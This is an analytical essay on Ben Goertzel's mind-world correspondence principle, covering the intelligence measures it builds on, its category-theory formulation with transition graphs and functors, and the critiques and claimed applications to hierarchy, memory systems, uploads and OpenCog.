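# Goertzel's mind-world correspondence principle

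## The problem: intelligence with limited resources

The mind-world correspondence principle is the conjecture that a system with limited resources can be intelligent in a given environment only if the structure of its mental activity matches the structure of that environment, at least in the parts that matter to its goals. Ben Goertzel announced it in a blog post, *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, on 18 September 2011. Goertzel works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can handle many kinds of tasks rather than one, and his projects include the open-source system OpenCog.

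The principle came out of a series of short theory papers. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel proposed counting something as simple if it is easy to communicate among embodied agents who share an environment. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) supplied measures of intelligence that the later argument uses, but did not state the principle. The principle was still absent in March 2011, when Goertzel listed five of these papers in the post *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence* and remarked that they proved "no deep, interesting theorems". The post aimed to understand intelligence that runs on feasible amounts of computing, which the best-developed mathematical theory of the time did little to explain.

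### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a single definition of intelligence that would fit humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Such a definition cannot assume that the subject understands instructions, so they use rewards, much as people who test animals use food. They acknowledge that a low score may mean the subject never worked out what the task was.

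In their setting an agent is anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far. An environment is whatever answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The two take turns, which produces a history: action, observation, reward, action, observation, reward. Formally the agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for any history. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

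Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Such a weighting over possible environments or goals is called a prior. Some prior is unavoidable. Human intelligence tests already require a decision about how much each ability should count, a problem Legg and Hutter call "fundamental".

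Hutter had earlier described the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable, but a cut-down version, AIXItl, is computable in principle. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes roughly how it works. At each step, AIXItl searches all programs up to a length l and a running time t, finds the shortest one that maximises expected reward, and uses it to choose the next move. If l is a thousand bits, about 125 characters of text, AIXItl has to search some 10^301 programs before every move.

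The formula for Υ has no term for computing resources, so it doesn't favor machines that could be built over ones that couldn't. Goertzel and Monroe (2017) point out in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that with near-infinite computing power, a very brief program is enough for nearly optimal intelligence. Most of the difficulty of building a mind therefore comes from limited resources, which Υ leaves out. This criticism is fairer when applied to a design guide than to a definition. Legg and Hutter set out to write a definition, though they also hoped for something that could serve as a practical test.

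### Goertzel's three measures

The 2010 paper, which Goertzel presented at the AGI-10 conference, keeps the same agents and environments but allows any prior ν over environments in place of the weights 2^(−K(μ)). Changing the programming language used to measure K would also change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. But Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) argue in *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their book *Engineering General Intelligence*, that the universal prior always falls off exponentially, whereas the weights that suit a real situation might fall off at some other rate.

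The paper also separates goals from environments. A goal, g, is a function that assigns a reward to a stretch of history, so that one kitchen can serve for the goal of cooking and for the goal of cleaning. A second prior, γ(g, μ), says how much a goal counts in a particular environment; catching fish might count for a lot beside a lake and for nothing in a desert. Pragmatic general intelligence, in the notation of Goertzel's 2021 review, is

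Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · V(π, μ, g, T),

summed over environments, goals and time intervals T. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge that goal over an interval of that length and 0 if it does not: nobody judges a harvest after ten seconds. V is now the reward the agent can expect for pursuing g in μ during T. If both priors are the universal one, the measure reduces to Legg and Hutter's. With other priors the sum may fail to converge, and Goertzel defines the measure only for the cases where it does.

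An invented example shows how much depends on ν. Suppose the only goal is to fetch a named object, there is one suitable time interval, and the two environments are a forest and a warehouse with numbered shelves. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the warehouse and 0.3 in the forest. Agent B can expect 0.5 in the warehouse and 0.6 in the forest.

| | Warehouse 0.8, forest 0.2 | Warehouse 0.2, forest 0.8 |
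|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Agent B | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Agent A does better under the first prior and agent B under the second, although neither agent has changed. They tie when the prior gives the warehouse three sevenths of the weight.

The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, accounts for computing resources. Let η(Q) be the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources on a task, with time, memory and energy combined into one number. The measure multiplies each term of the sum for Π by η(Q)/Q and sums over Q as well. If A always uses two units and B one, A's scores fall to 0.39 and 0.21, and B scores higher under both priors.

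Dividing by cost can favor an agent that does very little. A third agent that earns only 0.05 in either environment, at a cost of 0.01, scores 5, more than eight times B's best score. The formula also averages reward and the reciprocal of cost separately. An agent that fails on half its runs at a cost of 1, and earns a reward of 1 on the other half at a cost of 100, scores about 0.25, although its reward per unit of cost averages 0.005 across runs. In the 2021 review, Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating low cost and goal achievement as separate objectives and balancing them. That would stop the nearly idle agent from winning outright, but it would leave some pairs of agents unranked.

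The third measure, intellectual breadth, distinguishes general from narrow AI. A narrow AI is a system with high efficient pragmatic general intelligence but low breadth. For each context (an environment, a goal and an interval), the agent's reward per unit of resources used is multiplied by the priors, and the results are scaled to sum to 1. Breadth is the entropy of that distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, which is largest when the agent's success is spread evenly. With the warehouse and the forest weighted equally, A's breadth is 0.81 bits and B's is 0.99, out of a possible 1.

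Breadth doesn't measure how intelligent a system is. Goertzel and colleagues observe that a system about equally dumb in all contexts would have high breadth. They also concede that the definition ignores dependencies between contexts, which is a more serious weakness than it sounds. A program that can only play chess has a breadth of zero if chess counts as one context, but 6.6 bits if chess is split into a hundred nearly identical variants.

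No animal or program experiences a weighted sample of all environments, so nobody can measure these scores directly. Goertzel and colleagues treat them as counterfactual, describing how a system would perform if it were pursuing a given goal in a given environment for a reward. They use a second agent, chosen for its skill at predicting what the system does, and score that agent's model of the system. This lets them apply the measures to people, who mostly pursue things like love or world peace without any external reward signal. It also makes the score depend on extrapolation from the one environment where the system has been observed, and predictions about very different environments are the most likely to be wrong.

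### From finite resources to minds and worlds

The argument for the principle starts from the fact that every real system has finite resources and therefore does some things better than others. So a theory of real intelligence has to relate minds to worlds, where a world is an environment together with a set of goals defined in it.

Goertzel and Monroe support the first step with physics, since quantum theory and relativity limit how much information processing fits into a given amount of space, time and energy. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but those limits are far above what any brain or computer achieves. More ordinary limits shape actual minds, such as having to act before prey escapes.

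The second step is less secure than it looks, because limited resources make intelligence uneven only when some tasks exceed those resources. A small computer can play noughts and crosses and many other small games perfectly. Goertzel and Monroe do give persuasive examples of unevenness in humans, who are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen, and most of whom are better at seduction than at factoring large numbers. They conclude that a totally general intelligence is "a fiction", though perhaps a useful mathematical one.

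Even then, a finite agent can do equally well in every environment if it does badly in all of them. Suppose there are 2^20 environments, a little over a million, and each is a lock that gives a reward for one particular 20-bit code and allows a thousand tries. An agent that works through a fixed list of codes will open at most a thousand of the locks and fail at all the others. An agent that guesses at random has the same chance, about one in a thousand, at every lock. The second step therefore supports only a claim about systems that do well somewhere. This exception doesn't undermine the principle as Goertzel announced it, which covers only organisms with "a reasonably high level of intelligence" in their world.

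A mind with the right expectations has an advantage when experience is limited, just as it does when computing power is limited. More computing power would not open the locks, because AIXI would get the same thousand tries. Goertzel and colleagues similarly argue that over a long enough history AIXI would infer whatever priors were in force and approach the maximum score, but that if early rewards count for much more than late ones, it might do far worse than an agent designed with those priors in mind.

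*Engineering General Intelligence* offers the study of minds and worlds as one approach to a general theory, without claiming that a theory must take this form. That modest position seems right. If every capable system is better at some things than others, then its intelligence depends on its environment and goals, and a theory that describes only the system will be incomplete.

The principle is a stronger claim than that, because it concerns the internal structure of a mind. The measures have no variable for internal structure, because π is only a rule from histories to actions. Two programs with different internal structures get the same score if they behave alike and use the same amount of resources. Structure can therefore affect the score only through Q, the resources used. Deriving the principle from the measures would require showing that a mind whose structure does not match its world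 needs more resources for the same success. *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle* (Goertzel, 2013), which restated the idea for an IEEE symposium, accordingly limits the claim to systems capable of "efficiently achieving" their goals and leaves a precise theorem for later work.

There is some reason to expect such a link. Goertzel's 2021 review describes a practical system as doing something like what AIXItl does, but with a heuristic search instead of a brute-force one. The heuristic works well on average for the rewards and environments that the system actually meets. It saves effort by skipping possibilities, which is safe only where those possibilities seldom matter. For example, someone who looks for lost keys only in the rooms they used that day saves time because keys stay where people leave them. The search rule fits a regularity in the world, but it does not share the structure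 of the house, so this kind of fit is weaker than the structural match that the principle asserts.

### The choice of complexity measure

Goertzel and Monroe later objected that this way of measuring intelligence "always depends on who is defining the complexity measure". They grant that the choice stops mattering when descriptions are very long. Measuring K in two different programming languages gives results that differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other, which is negligible next to a description billions of bits long. Real intelligence, they say, works at a medium scale, where the translator may be as long as the descriptions themselves, and changing the language can reverse which of two environments counts as simpler. Because the weights are powers of two, a difference of a hundred bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30.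 The objection applies to Legg and Hutter's measure as much as to Goertzel's own.

Goertzel and Monroe suggest that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right language for modelling reality and the right way to measure complexity, after which the optimising is "mathematical crunching". If so, a measure of intelligence that starts from a given prior takes for granted much of what it was supposed to measure.

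This is only a limited problem for the principle, which concerns intelligence in a certain world relative to certain goals, because specifying the world and the goals already settles the choice of weights. But that choice can be circular. Agent A scores higher than agent B if the warehouse gets more than three sevenths of the weight, and someone who favors A could always find grounds for giving it that much. Similarly, an investigator who decides which features of a world matter by looking at what a mind handles well will find that the mind fits its world, whatever the mind is like. The weights therefore need an independent source. Goertzel and colleagues call the right priors for everyday human life a critical open question. Their candidate, the embodied communication prior from 2009, bases its weights on what embodied agents can easily convey to one another, which depends on the agents'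 minds as well as their surroundings.

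## The principle stated exactly

Informally, the principle is that there should be a mapping from goal-directed sequences of world-states to sequences of mind-states, such that a world-sequence made of two parts maps to a mind-sequence made of two corresponding parts. Goertzel calls such a mapping "nice". For example, a hospital robot might carry meals from the kitchen to the lift and then from the lift to a ward. Its control system goes through a series of states on the way. Under a nice mapping, that series also splits in two, with one part for each leg of the trip.

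Goertzel and colleagues like this version because it relates the way a world divides into parts to the way a mind does. These parts are stages in time, such as the earlier and later stretches of a trip. A conclusion about components, such as the rooms of a hospital or a mind's memory and perception, therefore needs a further argument.

The formal version replaces "nice" with a technical property. In the 2011 post *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, Goertzel states that if an organism is reasonably intelligent in a world, judged by certain goals, then "the mind-world path transfer function is a goal-weighted approximate functor". Chapter 10 of *Engineering General Intelligence* defines the terms, and Goertzel and colleagues say there that the mathematics serves, for now, mainly to make the ideas clear.

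### States, links and paths

The construction starts from any system: a robot, a person, an environment, or an environment together with a body. Goertzel and colleagues represent the system as a transition graph. Each node is a state-set, meaning a fuzzy set of the system's states. Membership in a fuzzy set comes in degrees, so a robot two metres from the lift might belong to the state-set "at the lift" to degree 0.7. Each link has a direction and a weight. The weight of the link from B to A is

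P(o(S, A, t(T)) | o(S, B, T)).

Here o(S, B, T) means that system S is in state-set B during T. T is a probability distribution over moments, and t(T) is a distribution that comes after T. The weight is therefore the chance that the system will be in A later, given that it is in B now.

The probability of moving from one state to another depends on t, the time allowed for the move. If the robot is at the lift, its chance of being on the ward is close to 0 after one second but might be 0.9 after three minutes. The same hospital therefore has different graphs at different time-scales, and a mind that matches one may not match another.

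A goal is a node in the environment's graph, such as "meal on the ward", and the robot pursues it by following a path to that node. This is narrower than in Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence, where a goal assigns a reward to a whole stretch of history. The goal "visit every ward once a day" depends on the route taken, so it can be a node only if the states record where the robot has been.

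A path is a chain of links, each of which begins where the last one ended. A world-path is a path through the environment's graph, and a mind-path is a path through the organism's. If P ends at the node where Q begins, P\*Q is the path that follows P and then Q. Goertzel and colleagues mention that one can drop links whose weight is below some threshold. Some such step seems necessary, because otherwise almost every node would link to almost every other with a tiny probability, and nearly any sequence of states would count as a path.

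### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end join into a third, and when several arrows join, the grouping doesn't affect the result. Every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when it joins another arrow. The nodes and paths of a graph form a category called its free category, in which a node's identity arrow is the path of length zero at that node. "Free" means that two paths count as the same only if they use the same links in the same order. The robot's world and mind each have their own category.

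A functor F from the world category to the mind category sends each node to a node and each path to a path between the corresponding nodes. It sends identity arrows to identity arrows, and it satisfies

F(P\*Q) = F(P)\*F(Q).

This equation is the exact form of "two parts go to two corresponding parts". It is a weaker requirement than it looks, because arbitrary choices can satisfy it. Every path in a free category is a series of single links, so anyone can build a functor by picking a mind state-set for each world state-set and any suitable mind-path for each link, then joining these mind-paths for longer paths. The equation does rule out dependence on context, so the robot has to go through the same mental steps on the way to the lift whether or not it is going on to the ward.

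The principle is about one particular map, which depends on how the mind behaves. Goertzel and colleagues first define a transfer function M for states, where M(W) is the probability distribution over the state-sets that the organism tends to be in when its environment is in W. They then extend this to paths. The path transfer function maps a world-path P to the highest-weight mind-path that spans all the mind state-sets M assigns to the nodes of P.

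Taken literally, this definition fails on a return trip. It uses the set of nodes on P, which ignores the order of the visits. A trip from the kitchen to the lift has the same two nodes as the trip back, so both get the same mind-path, say from k to l. Joining the images of the two trips would mean going from k to l and then starting from k again, which is not a path. Even a robot whose mental states copied the hospital one for one would therefore fail the test.

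The obvious repair, requiring the mind-path to visit the matching state-sets in the right order, makes the test too easy. Suppose M maps each world state-set to one mind state-set, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its links. The best path through a list of stops is then the best path for each leg, joined together. So composition holds exactly for every such mind, intelligent or not, as long as the paths exist.

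Letting F(P) be the mind-path that typically accompanies P is probably closer to what Goertzel intended. A mind can then satisfy the principle or fail to, and its errors reflect how much its activity on one part of a path depends on the rest of the path.

### Approximation and goal weights

No real mind is likely to satisfy the equation exactly. An approximate functor is a map for which the distance

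d(F(P\*Q), F(P)\*F(Q))

is small on average, where d measures how far apart two mind-paths are. Goertzel and colleagues call this "a fairly big step" mathematically, because a category has no distances of its own. They do not expect a real problem, since there are many natural metrics on the paths of a graph. However, the choice of metric affects which minds pass, and "small" has no threshold. The metric also has to cover cases where F(P) ends at one node and F(Q) begins at another, so that there is no joined path to compare.

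The average also needs weights. Goertzel and colleagues consider using the Levin universal distribution, which gives more weight to computationally simpler things. They also consider giving more weight to paths that lead toward goal nodes, and they settle on a balance of the two. A goal-weighted approximate functor is a map whose average error is small under such weights.

The hospital robot illustrates this, with invented numbers. Let d run from 0, for identical mind-paths, to 1. On the route from the kitchen to the ward, the composition error is 0.05, because the robot looks up the ward before the full trip but not before a trip that ends at the lift. The other steps are the same. On a second route, across a courtyard to a disused storeroom, the error is 0.8, because the robot manages either half alone but loses its position on the full trip and begins a long search.

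The plain average of the two errors is 0.425. If the goals give the ward route a weight of 0.9 and the storeroom route 0.1, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. If the hospital moved its kitchen deliveries to the storeroom and the weights were reversed, the same robot would have a weighted average of 0.725.

Goal weighting reduces the influence of irrelevant routes but does not remove it. The storeroom hardly matters to the robot's work, yet it contributes 0.08 of the 0.125 error, nearly two thirds. Composition error is also not always a defect, since looking up the ward in advance is sensible.

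The preference for simple paths is harder to justify. Suppose a third route to the ward, for days when the lift is broken, takes forty turns to describe. It leads to the goal, and following it probably takes more intelligence than following the usual route, but a preference for simplicity would give it little weight. How serious this problem is depends on how simplicity is balanced against goals, and Goertzel and colleagues give no formula for that.

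### A mind that never changes

Now suppose the robot's mental state never changes. M sends every world state-set to the same node m, and F sends every world-path to the path of length zero at m. Joining that path to itself gives the same path, so F(P\*Q) = F(P)\*F(Q) for every P and Q. The error is 0 under any metric and any weights. This is lower than the working robot's error, even though the inert robot's mental state reflects nothing about the world.

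The definitions probably allow the constant map. Goertzel and colleagues describe a functor as a mapping that "preserves object identities" as well as composition. The phrase probably refers to the usual requirement in category theory that identity arrows go to identity arrows, which the constant map meets. If it meant that different objects must stay different, it would exclude the constant map, but it would also exclude every finite mind, since a finite mind must treat some different states of the world alike.

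This makes the principle less informative but doesn't refute it, because the principle gives a condition that intelligent organisms meet and allows that unintelligent ones may meet it too. In the abstract of the 2013 paper *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, Goertzel wrote that the principle "heavily constrains" the structure of any system that can achieve its goals efficiently, but a condition that an inert system meets perfectly cannot impose such a constraint by itself.

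The gap matters even more in an application Goertzel suggested in the 2011 post. Mind X would be a valid upload of mind Y, meaning a faithful copy in a new medium, if there is a fairly accurate approximate functor from X's transition graph to Y's. Such a functor always exists, because everything in X can be mapped to a single state of Y, so a chess program would qualify as a valid upload of any human being.

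One possible extra condition is faithfulness. *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which a faithful functor never sends two different arrows between the same two objects to the same arrow. This excludes the constant map wherever two routes connect the same two places, but not on a one-way conveyor belt, where only one path leads from any point to any later point. To exclude the constant map there too, the functor must also keep different state-sets different.

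Requiring different images for all different states and paths would ask too much of a finite mind, so a more reasonable condition is that two states or paths must have different images whenever the difference between them matters for reaching the goal. The robot could then treat two identical corridors alike, but it would have to distinguish the ward from the floor below.

This condition would also close a related loophole. Goertzel and colleagues give no rule for how coarse a state-set may be, so an investigator could put all of a busy robot's mental states into one state-set and get the constant map again. If the mapping has to preserve goal-relevant differences, that description of the robot fails, provided the graph of the world is fine enough to show those differences.

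The chapter contains two hints of a stronger requirement. Goertzel and colleagues write that designing for the principle means giving a system mind-state sequences that "correspond meaningfully" to world-state sequences, and an unchanging mind-state does not meet this condition. They also argue that if an organism with limited resources must reliably pass from one mind-state to another to be intelligent, it should represent the two so that the transition takes very little computation, for example by using codes that share many bits. Where one world state-set is a subset of another, its representation might be a physical part of the other's.

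Requiring easy transitions would not by itself exclude the constant map, since staying in the same state takes no effort. Combined with the requirement to keep goal-relevant states apart, it would be a substantial claim, because states that follow one another on the way to a goal would need representations that are different but easy to move between.

### Changes in the wording, 2011 to 2021

The two versions Goertzel gave in 2011 are not equivalent. The informal one requires only that some nice mapping exists, whereas the formal one concerns the path transfer function specifically. Since a constant map exists for every mind, every mind satisfies the informal version unless the word "corresponding" substantially restricts the mapping. The informal version also covers only goal-directed sequences, while the formal one covers all paths and weights them unequally. If the trip to the ward is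 the robot's only goal-directed sequence, its error is 0.05 by the informal standard and 0.125 by the formal one.

The abstract of the 2013 paper repeats the informal wording. The paper extends the framework to memory systems and uses natural transformations, which are systematic ways of passing from one functor to another, to describe how a mind develops.

The 2014 book keeps both versions, and Goertzel and colleagues call the informal one "clunkier and less accurate". They add a looser paraphrase of the formal version, in which a natural correspondence must hold at least for the sequences that lead to relevant goals. They say the principle is "not quite a formal mathematical statement" because it lacks quantifiers, and they expect that working on a proof would show how to add them. A finished statement would have to specify whether the claim covers every sufficiently intelligent organism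 or only most of them, and how small the error must be at a given level of intelligence.

The claim changed in 2017, when Goertzel and Monroe presented the principle as requiring that the internal dynamics of a system with limited resources display "many of the same high-level dynamical patterns" as its environment. They cite the 2011 paper for this, but sharing patterns is a different property from preserving composition, and a mind can have either without the other. The unchanging mind, for example, preserves composition but shares none of the environment's patterns of change.

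For the opposite case, suppose a ward's day has four phases. A robot's mental activity also cycles through four phases at the same speed, but starts at a random phase each morning. The two have the same pattern, yet the robot's phase gives no information about the ward's. Under the book's rule, M assigns all four mental phases to every phase of the ward, so every world-path gets the same circuit through all four. Mapping two consecutive stretches of the day separately gives two circuits, but mapping them as one stretch gives only one, so composition fails.

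Evidence for one version is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. Finding that brains and their surroundings are both full of hierarchies would support the 2017 version, but it would not test whether composition is preserved. The 2017 version is closer to what most people would mean by a mind that matches its world, and it excludes the unchanging mind in any environment that has high-level patterns. But it doesn't mention goals, and it leaves open which patterns count as high-level and how many of them a mind must share.

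In the 2021 review, Goertzel brought goals back, writing that symmetries and other regularities in the environments and goals an intelligence has to deal with should be mappable, by "(uncertain) morphisms", to corresponding regularities in the system's structure and dynamics. A morphism is a map that preserves some kind of structure. For example, if two wards are mirror images, the robot might handle both with one routine and a switch between left and right. A map that sends every symmetry to "change nothing" is also a morphism, and as with the constant map, only the word "corresponding" rules it out. Goertzel adds that the earlier paper formalised the correspondence only "roughly".

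## What the principle is meant to explain

Goertzel uses the principle to explain why minds are hierarchical. He has also connected it with the different kinds of memory, mental development and the design of AI systems. In each case, it matters whether the principle implies the result or is only consistent with it.

### Hierarchy

In the 2011 post *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, Goertzel asks why real minds seem to be full of hierarchical structures. He suggests this is probably because the world is full of hierarchies that matter to goals, and he writes that the principle "explains exactly why" any intelligent mind has to reflect them.

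In *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) "strongly suspect" that looking for hierarchical patterns works because of the particular structure of the everyday world and would not work in every possible environment, but they concede that this is hard to formulate and defend. They connect the principle to hierarchy through successive refinement, in which an organism understands a situation roughly, then better, until it knows enough to reach its goal. A hospital robot looking for a patient might learn which building the patient is in, then which floor, then which room. They believe that world-paths of this kind will turn out to correspond to mind-paths that also refine step by step. In their view, minds ultimately contain so many hierarchies because hierarchies make many goals reachable in this way.

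This doesn't follow from the functor equation. A functor could map the robot's three-stage search to three unrelated mental codes, say 17, 4 and 92, with nothing to mark the floor as part of the building. Paths record the order of states, but not which sets of states contain others. To produce a hierarchy in the mind, the mapping would also have to preserve containment. The example is also partly circular, because knowing the floor is a fact about the robot, not the hospital. If the world-path already consists of stages in the robot's knowledge, it is no surprise that the robot's mind goes through the same stages.

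Limited resources provide a better argument. Suppose the hospital has four buildings, each with five floors of twenty rooms, and someone in each building and on each floor knows whether the patient is there. The robot then needs at most 4 + 5 + 20 = 29 enquiries, whereas checking every room could take 400. But a robot with enough memory could keep a flat table of patients and rooms and look up the answer in one step. So a hierarchical mind is efficient in a hierarchical world under some conditions, which depend on the time and memory needed rather than on how paths compose.

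One reader of the 2011 post pointed out that Jeff Hawkins had already written in *On Intelligence* that the cortex's hierarchy stores a model of the world's hierarchy. Goertzel replied that this was a commonplace in neuroscience and that he wanted to derive it from "a solid theoretical framework". That reasonably answers the question of originality, but it makes the derivation his entire contribution, and in his own book he only expects that one will be found.

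Another reader, David, asked whether people might instead see the world as hierarchical because their cortex is hierarchical. Goertzel did not reply in the comments. The principle can't settle the matter, since it describes a match between mind and world without specifying which produced it. The hospital example suggests a partial answer. If the staff assigned patients to rooms at random and kept no records by building or floor, a hierarchical search would save no effort, however hierarchical the robot's mind. Where such methods reliably save effort, something in the world must make them work. A weaker form of David's worry survives, because people with hierarchical minds built the hospital, and they may mostly notice the regularities that such minds can use.

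David vaguely remembered Hawkins arguing later that hierarchy serves only efficiency and reuse. Goertzel's 2021 review makes a related point, that hierarchical knowledge depends on an algebraic property of the mind's operations. Roughly, combining several elements must take the same resources however the mind groups them. This is compatible with the principle's explanation, since the mind's operations may make hierarchies possible while the world makes them useful. But if hierarchy also has causes inside the mind, finding it there is weaker evidence for the principle.

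### Kinds of memory

Two years before announcing the principle, Goertzel (2009) tried in *The Embodied Communication Prior* to explain why minds have several kinds of memory. Goertzel and Monroe later called the embodied communication prior "a subtler example of the same principle".

The prior gives more weight to whatever embodied agents can easily describe to one another. (The book's definition actually makes the weight proportional to the "difficulty" of describing something. This must be a slip, because the book goes on to call things with a high weight simple.) Goertzel and colleagues distinguish five ways of communicating and define a type of knowledge by each:

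| Way of communicating | Example | Knowledge it conveys best |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Stating a rule that covers many situations | Declarative |
| Demonstrative | Performing a task for someone to copy | Procedural |
| Depictive | Drawing what something looks like | Sensory |
| Indicative | Pointing at something | Attentional |
| Intentional | Making one's own goal clear | Intentional |

Episodic knowledge, or knowledge of particular events, has no row of its own. The book treats it as a mixture of declarative, sensory and sometimes procedural knowledge, while the 2009 paper groups it with sensory knowledge.

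The step from communication to memory needs a further assumption, which Goertzel and colleagues call the naturalness of knowledge categories. The assumption is that items of one type share many properties that items of other types mostly lack. If so, methods that work well for procedures will often work badly for facts, and an efficient mind should have specialised methods for each type and for interactions between types.

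They call a system cognitively complete if it can handle each of the five types of knowledge in two kinds of learning, analysis and synthesis, and in three settings: alone, as the dominant type among others, and in a mixture where no type dominates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, though one learning method may cover several. They hypothesize that, under this prior and the naturalness assumption, cognitive completeness is necessary and sufficient for efficient general intelligence at the level of an intelligent adult. They acknowledge that they are very far from a proof.

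This argument depends mostly on the naturalness assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Goertzel and colleagues support it only by appealing to common sense. Even if knowledge does fall into natural types, separate methods are better only if the gain from specialising outweighs the resources needed to build and coordinate them. A single method that handled all five types fairly well might need fewer.

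The focus on communication raises a different problem. People learn to balance on a bicycle and remember how for decades, but the prior gives this skill little weight because it is hard to convey by any of the five means. Rats learn both skills and maze layouts without explaining either to each other, which suggests that some divisions of memory have little to do with communication. Pointing works only between creatures that can already direct their attention, so the prior partly assumes the attentional system it is supposed to explain.

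This argument doesn't rely on the path version of the principle, because that version concerns stages in time, while memory systems are components. The embodied communication prior is an example of mind-world correspondence in the loose sense that a mind should suit its surroundings, but it doesn't follow from the formal principle.

### Memory systems as categories

Goertzel and Matthew Iklé model each type of memory as a category, with functors that map one type to another, in a paper Goertzel released in the March 2011 post *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence*. For example, a robot's declarative memory might contain the facts that the lift goes to the second floor and that the ward is left of the lift. A functor from declarative to procedural memory could map each fact to an action, and map the combination of the two facts to the two actions in sequence.

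Goertzel hypothesizes in the paper that a mind may find shorter paths by combining several types of memory than by using only one. This is an example of cognitive synergy, his term for different mental processes helping each other past obstacles. Working out a route from facts alone might take nine steps, while recalling a similar trip and adapting it might take four. Adding routes to a graph can never make the shortest path longer if the existing distances stay the same, so the hypothesis is informative only if the reduction in length is substantial and outweighs the effort of translating between memories.

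Goertzel and colleagues put this material in an appendix to their book because, they wrote, it was "so speculative". The abstract of the 2013 paper *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle* describes a treatment of declarative, procedural and episodic memory "in a manner consistent with" the principle. That wording is accurate because the principle allows a mind to have three memory systems but does not require three rather than one or ten.

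### Development and uploads

The 2013 paper also describes how minds develop, using natural transformations. Let F be the functor from world to mind before the robot learns something, and G the functor afterwards. A natural transformation η assigns to each world node A a mind-path η_A from F(A) to G(A), leading from the old mental state for A to the new one. For every world-path P from A to B, it must satisfy

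F(P)\*η_B = η_A\*G(P).

Going through the trip the old way and then updating must therefore give the same result as updating first and then going through the trip the new way.

In the mind category that the book defines, this condition excludes much ordinary learning. Two paths in this category are equal only if they have the same links, so both sides of the equation must have the same length. On a round trip that starts and ends in the kitchen, A and B are the same node, so η_A appears on both sides and its length cancels, which means F(P) and G(P) must be equally long. If practice shortens the robot's mental activity on this trip from ten steps to six, no natural transformation connects the old functor with the new one. An approximate version of the equation might avoid this problem, and so might a rule that treats mental routes with the same outcome as equal.

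Even with a workable definition, development would not follow from the principle. The principle requires a good mapping at each stage of a mind's life, but it does not require successive mappings to be related in any particular way. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) applies the same tool to processes that help each other when one gets stuck, and associates them with functors linked by natural transformations.

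Goertzel extends his proposed test for a faithful mind upload in a similar way. He suggests that if the original person survives the copying, the copy remains a good upload as long as a natural transformation connects the functors between the two minds as both change. He adds that the copy might not want to stay aligned. The extra condition still doesn't exclude the constant map, because if the functor remains the same constant map, the path of length zero is a natural transformation from the earlier functor to the later one.

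### Designing minds and worlds

Goertzel and colleagues hope that a general theory of intelligence could show how to design a world that fosters a certain sort of mind, and how to design a mind for the challenges of a certain world. Given a description of an environment and some goals, such a theory would specify the structure and dynamics that a system with limited resources should have. They present their chapter on the everyday human world as a set of concrete instances of the principle.

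Much of that chapter concerns naive physics, the rough theories of the physical world that people pick up through experience. For example, someone can press harder to spread peanut butter than jelly without using fluid dynamics. Another example, from Aaron Sloman, is a child who stretches a rubber band around pins to make letters. The child can learn how moving a pin changes the shape, and that the band can cross over itself.

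To foster a roughly human-like mind, Goertzel and colleagues propose a virtual environment called BlocksNBeadsWorld. It would have approximately Newtonian physics and several forms of matter, including liquids and pastes, which an AI could transform, combine and arrange with tools. They suspect that much human thought relies on metaphors from handling such materials, so an AI without that experience might be highly intelligent but think radically differently from humans. They admit that a world of solid blocks might be enough, or that human intelligence might depend on details such as water, dirt and hair. Raising copies of the same system in both kinds of world would help answer this question, which they say needs experiments.

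Their discussion of the body is uneven. They reasonably point out that people who are totally blind or deaf can have normal intelligence, so neither sense is essential to it. But they also write that the liver seems to store some memories, so that transplant recipients sometimes acquire the donor's taste in music, and there is no good evidence for this.

The main issue in designing a mind is how much of the world's structure to build in. Goertzel and colleagues agree that a sufficiently intelligent system could in principle infer that structure from data, and they cite work by Ben Kuipers and colleagues in which learning algorithms inferred some basics of space and time. But they argue that doing this thoroughly would take far more computing power than starting with the structure in place. The principle is neutral on this empirical conjecture about learning, because it requires a match between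 mind and world without specifying whether a designer, evolution or experience should produce it.

The requirements for BlocksNBeadsWorld come mostly from research on naive physics and from guesses about human thinking. To derive them from the principle, someone would have to draw the transition graphs of a world with pastes and a world without, and show that the two worlds require different minds. Goertzel and colleagues list studying the transition graphs of real environments among their next steps.

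### The influence on OpenCog

Goertzel wrote in March 2011, six months before announcing the principle, that the OpenCog design was "not derived from" his theory papers. He had created it independently, from many of the same intuitions, and hoped the theory and engineering would eventually converge. At the time he spent perhaps 5% of his working hours on this theory.

The history of the design supports this account. Goertzel and colleagues date the core ideas of CogPrime, the design that OpenCog partly implements, to 1995 and 1996. The earlier theory was more closely connected to the project. In February 2009, Goertzel presented the design in the context of cognitive synergy theory, which builds on the embodied communication prior.

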